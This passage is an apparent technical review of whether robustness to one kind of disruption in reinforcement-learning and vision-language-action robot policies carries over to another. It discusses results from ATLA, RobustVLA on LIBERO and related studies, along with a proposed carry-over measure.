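| Actions | ATLA-SA-PPO | Observations |
| Transition dynamics | DR-SAC | Transition dynamics |
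| Delayed execution | DR-SAC | Transition dynamics |

ATLA-SA-PPO is the version of ATLA with both a memory and a smoothing penalty. DR-SAC is SAC trained with domain randomization. Each led on the disruption it was designed for and also on one it was not. The leaders among the offline methods varied. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disruption a method was designed for does not fully predict where it will do best, and that the ranking also depends on the task and the exact disruption.

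### When robustness can carry over

ATLA-SA-PPO's lead on actions is evidence that robustness to one disruption can carry over to another. So are the results for the online methods in the first row of the table of gains, which are ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC, a method for avoiding misleading correlations. None of them trained with changed physics, but on tests that consisted mostly of such changes, they gained nearly as much as methods that did.

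It is most plausible that robustness to one disruption will carry over to another when both have the same effect. In the two-door example, suppose the signal is accurate but the controls swap the two doors half the time. If each door is equally likely to hold the reward, every policy gets the same average reward as it would with the faulty signal. T gets 0.5 and S gets 0.6, so S is the better choice under either disruption.

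Training against one disruption can also teach a habit that helps with another. An agent that trains with false observations often takes actions that don't suit its true state, so to do well it has to avoid situations where one wrong action would be disastrous. For example, a hopping robot might keep its body further from the angle at which it falls, and that margin would also help if the motors caused the error.

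There is less reason to expect carry-over in the other direction, from disrupted actions to disrupted observations. An agent that trains with faulty motors but accurate sensors sees the result of each mistake, so it learns how to recover without learning that its sensor readings may be wrong.

ATLA-SA-PPO's memory is another possible explanation. In one of their action tests, Chen and colleagues add 0.05 to every motor command. A policy with a history of 100 steps could infer this offset from the robot's movements.

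The lead may also have little to do with false observations. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, while ordinary PPO trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it too, but the extra training could account for some of the gain. A fairer test of whether robustness carries over would train PPO with the same memory, for the same number of steps, on accurate observations, and then disrupt the actions of both policies.

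A remedy for one disruption may carry over only partly to another. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three simulated robots with noise in the observations or actions. Neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new data, so some agents restarted their networks from scratch every 200,000 steps while keeping their stored experience. The relative advantage of these resets grew with the amount of observation noise, but not with the amount of action noise, though resets still helped there. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, made resets less effective at every level of observation noise tested, but with action noise the combination did better than resets alone.

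### Models that act on images and instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs commands for a robot. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, π0.5, on the battery-insertion task from the previous section. The fine-tuned model kept 95% of its nominal performance under the strongest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur.

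The figures measure how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration, not how often insertion succeeded. This robot system was much more sensitive to blurred images than to the tested changes in gravity. But the joint controllers may have corrected for gravity without any change in the model's commands, so the result may not show that the model itself learned to handle gravity.

In *RobustVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They disrupted the images in five ways, including rotating them and hiding part of the scene. In separate tests, they added Gaussian noise to the actions, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They also tested rotated images combined with action noise of 0.1. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the models.

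| Model | Five image changes, average | Three levels of action noise, average | Rotation and noise together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 47.9 | 34.8 | 10.8 |
| π0 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| ReinboT | 61.0 | 49.5 | 48.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 80.8 | 50.5 | 78.2 |
| RobustVLA | 82.5 | 54.8 | 78.7 |

The models that did well with changed images mostly did well with noisy actions too. π0, however, did better than ReinboT on images and worse on actions. RIPT-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT were almost equal on images, but OpenVLA-OFT did better on actions and RIPT-VLA did much better in the combined test.

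The agreement between columns is only weak evidence that robustness carries over, because these are raw success rates and a model that is better at the tasks in general will tend to lead in every test. RobustVLA's results are not evidence of carry-over, because it was trained with both kinds of noise.

RobustVLA starts from a trained model and continues its training with PPO and two extra penalties. One discourages the model from responding steeply to small changes in its observations. The other discourages large changes in its average action from one update to the next. Zhang and colleagues derive the penalties from bounds on how much return the model can lose compared with an expert. Leaving out a shared factor, the bounds are

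$$\text{observation disruption:}\quad \epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \lambda\,\epsilon_s$$

$$\text{action disruption:}\quad \epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \sum_i \delta_i + \sigma\sqrt d$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$ is how much the initial model differs from the expert, $\lambda$ is the model's sensitivity to its observations, and $\epsilon_s$ is the largest observation error. In the second formula, $\delta_i$ is the size of update $i$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the action noise, and $d$ is the number of action dimensions. When both disruptions are present, the bound contains all of these terms.

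The formulas support using different remedies for the two stages. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the harm from observation errors but has no effect on $\sigma\sqrt d$, which no choice of policy can change. The formulas give less support to the second penalty, which limits the sum of $\delta_i$. That sum would be the same without any action noise, so limiting it controls how far training moves the model, not how well the model works with faulty motors. The shared factor also grows like $L_f^H$, where $L_f$ limits how fast differences between states can grow per step and $H$ is the number of steps. With $L_f = 1.1$ and $H = 100$, this is about 14,000, so the bound is useless as a guarantee of a success rate.

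The experiments provide better support. When Zhang and colleagues removed either penalty, success fell in a test that combined rotated images with noisy actions. Across the four task groups in that test, RobustVLA beat RIPT-VLA by only 0.5 points. A version that gradually increased the noise as the model improved did better, scoring 82.1.

### Several disruptions at once

A policy that withstands two disruptions separately may fail when they occur together, because one disruption can remove the alternative that the policy relies on under the other. In the two-door example, an agent that always used the better policy would switch to the passage when only the signal is faulty, losing 0.4, and would lose nothing when only the passage is blocked. If both occur, T earns 0.5 and S earns 0.3, so the agent loses 0.5.

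A compound disruption can also do less harm than one of its parts. S earns 0.3 when the passage is blocked half the time. If a random action also replaces its chosen one with probability 0.3, S earns 0.34, because the random actions sometimes take it through the rewarded door.

To judge whether disruptions interact, the tester needs a prediction of what they would do if they did not. One option is to multiply the shares of performance that the policy keeps under each disruption:

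$$\frac{R_{AB}}{R_0} \approx \frac{R_A}{R_0} \times \frac{R_B}{R_0}$$

where $R_0$ is the nominal score. If a policy keeps 80% of its score under one disruption and 70% under another, this predicts 56% for both. A much lower result suggests that they make each other worse. As with any share, a score of zero has to mean complete failure.

OpenVLA's results look like an example of this. It succeeded in 41.6% of episodes with rotated images, 53.6% with action noise of 0.1, and 10.8% with both. If it never failed without disruption, the predicted rate for both would be the product of the separate rates, 22.3%. A lower success rate without disruption would raise that prediction. But ReinboT succeeded in 48.7% of episodes with both disruptions, compared with 37.1% with rotation alone. Action noise is unlikely to improve success that much, so the combined test may have used a milder rotation or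 differed in some other way. Until that is clear, these results are not a reliable measure of how the disruptions interact.

Chen and colleagues tested compound disruptions on Hopper and Pusher, the robot arm that pushes an object to a goal. They based the disruptions on two earlier projects that transferred policies from simulation to real robots.

| | Hopper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|
| Transition dynamics | Friction, body mass, motor strength, pushes of 119 newtons | Arm mass, object mass, joint damping, motor strength |
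| Observations | None | Noise at 0.125 of each reading's spread |
| Actions | Noise of 0.06 | None |
| Timing | Action delay of one or two steps | Variable time between decisions |
| Task | None | Goal moved by 0.25 metres |

ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL were the strongest online and offline robust methods in the comparison, but with all the disruptions active, both scored less than half of their nominal score on both tasks. The combined disruption also did more harm than any of its parts alone. Good average results on single disruptions therefore do not guarantee acceptable performance when several occur together.

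Of the separate disruptions, changed dynamics lowered the score most on both tasks. The second-largest drop was about two-thirds on Hopper, from delayed actions, and about a quarter on Pusher, from the moved goal. Chen and colleagues explain that a hopping robot with delayed actions falls over, whereas a slower arm might still finish its task.

However, the dynamics category contains four changes on each task, while the others contain one each. Some of the ranges were also extreme. On Pusher, the arm's mass varied from 0.03 to 32 times its normal value, and the joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times. Unsurprisingly, these changes did more harm than fairly mild sensor noise.

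Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Four disruptions, one at each stage, have 15 possible combinations. A tester can learn much of what matters from nine: each disruption alone, all four together, and all four with one removed at a time. If removing the delay restores most of the score, for example, the delay is the best place to start repairs, even if it did little harm alone. (Each combination that includes the reward disruption needs a newly trained policy.)

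### Which stage does the most harm

Studies seem to disagree about whether robustness to one disruption carries over to another. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), Glossop and colleagues found that policies were more robust to disrupted actions than to disrupted observations or dynamics. They also found that methods designed for robustness did about as well as other methods. Chen and colleagues later found a modest advantage for robust methods.

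According to Bordne and Biedenkapp, the 2022 experiments used a cart that balances a pole. They tested harder tasks, a running four-legged robot and a walking humanoid, and found that even mild observation noise during training seriously hurt performance. Action noise caused a noticeable drop only at higher levels.

| Study | What it compared | What did the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Glossop and colleagues | Observations, actions and dynamics on a cart-pole | Observations and dynamics |
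| Gu and colleagues | Noise in observations and actions on HalfCheetah | Observations |
| Bordne and Biedenkapp | Noise in observations and actions in training | Observations |
| Wibowo and colleagues | Five changes in a grid world | Depended on the algorithm |
| Zhang and colleagues | Image changes and action noise on LIBERO | Actions |
| Chen and colleagues | Parts of compound disruptions on Hopper and Pusher | Dynamics |
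| Chen and colleagues | Eight disruptions of a battery-inserting robot, including blur and gravity | Image changes |

The results are compatible because the studies compared different disruptions. Gu and colleagues' HalfCheetah comparison did not include changed dynamics, so it cannot conflict with a finding that changed dynamics did the most harm on Hopper. The LIBERO tests included action noise of 0.3, at which even RobustVLA succeeded in only 22.7% of episodes, compared with 88.5% at 0.1. If the tests had stopped at 0.1, all six models in the LIBERO table would have seemed more vulnerable to image disruptions than to action noise.

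Small random errors in actions often do less harm than errors in observations, plausibly because observation noise also hides information the agent needs to correct its course. Bordne and Biedenkapp point out that the robot's dynamics transform action noise before it reaches the next state, so the noise may have less effect than its nominal size suggests. They cannot tell how much of the difference comes from this and how much from the missing information.

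This reasoning applies to small errors that change at every step, not to all action disruptions. On Hopper, delaying commands by one or two steps cut the score by about two-thirds, even though the size and direction of every command stayed the same. Asking which realistic disruption most harms a particular robot therefore makes more sense than ranking the four stages in general.

### Measuring carry-over

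Suppose a method trains a policy to withstand disruption A, and the tester wants to know whether this helps with disruption B. The tester can train a second policy with the same base algorithm, memory and number of steps, but without the defence. Let $R_0$ and $R_B$ be the defended policy's scores without disruption and under B, and let $R'_0$ and $R'_B$ be those of the undefended policy. The carry-over is

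$$C = (R_B - R'_B) - (R_0 - R'_0)$$

The second bracket matters because a defence may simply produce a better policy. If the defended policy scores 10 points higher both with and without B, then $C = 0$ and the defence has not reduced the loss from B.

We can treat S as a version of T with a defence against a faulty signal. For the faulty signal, $C = (0.6 - 0.5) - (0.6 - 1) = 0.5$. For the blocked passage, $C$ is −0.3, so S loses more reward than T. For random actions, $C$ is 0.12 because S loses less reward than T, but S still earns less overall, 0.58 compared with 0.86. A positive $C$ is therefore not enough to justify choosing the defended policy, and the tester should also report $R_B$ and $R'_B$.

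A large $C$ for one version of B may not hold for others, as PIE-G's results with easy and hard camera changes show.

Published robustness claims often rest on a few kinds of disruption. Wibowo and colleagues classified eleven earlier experiments, none of which changed the observation mechanism or the way a program computes the policy's actions. They chose the experiments as illustrations, so the sample doesn't show how common such tests are. Still, those eleven results provide no direct evidence about robustness to a faulty sensor.
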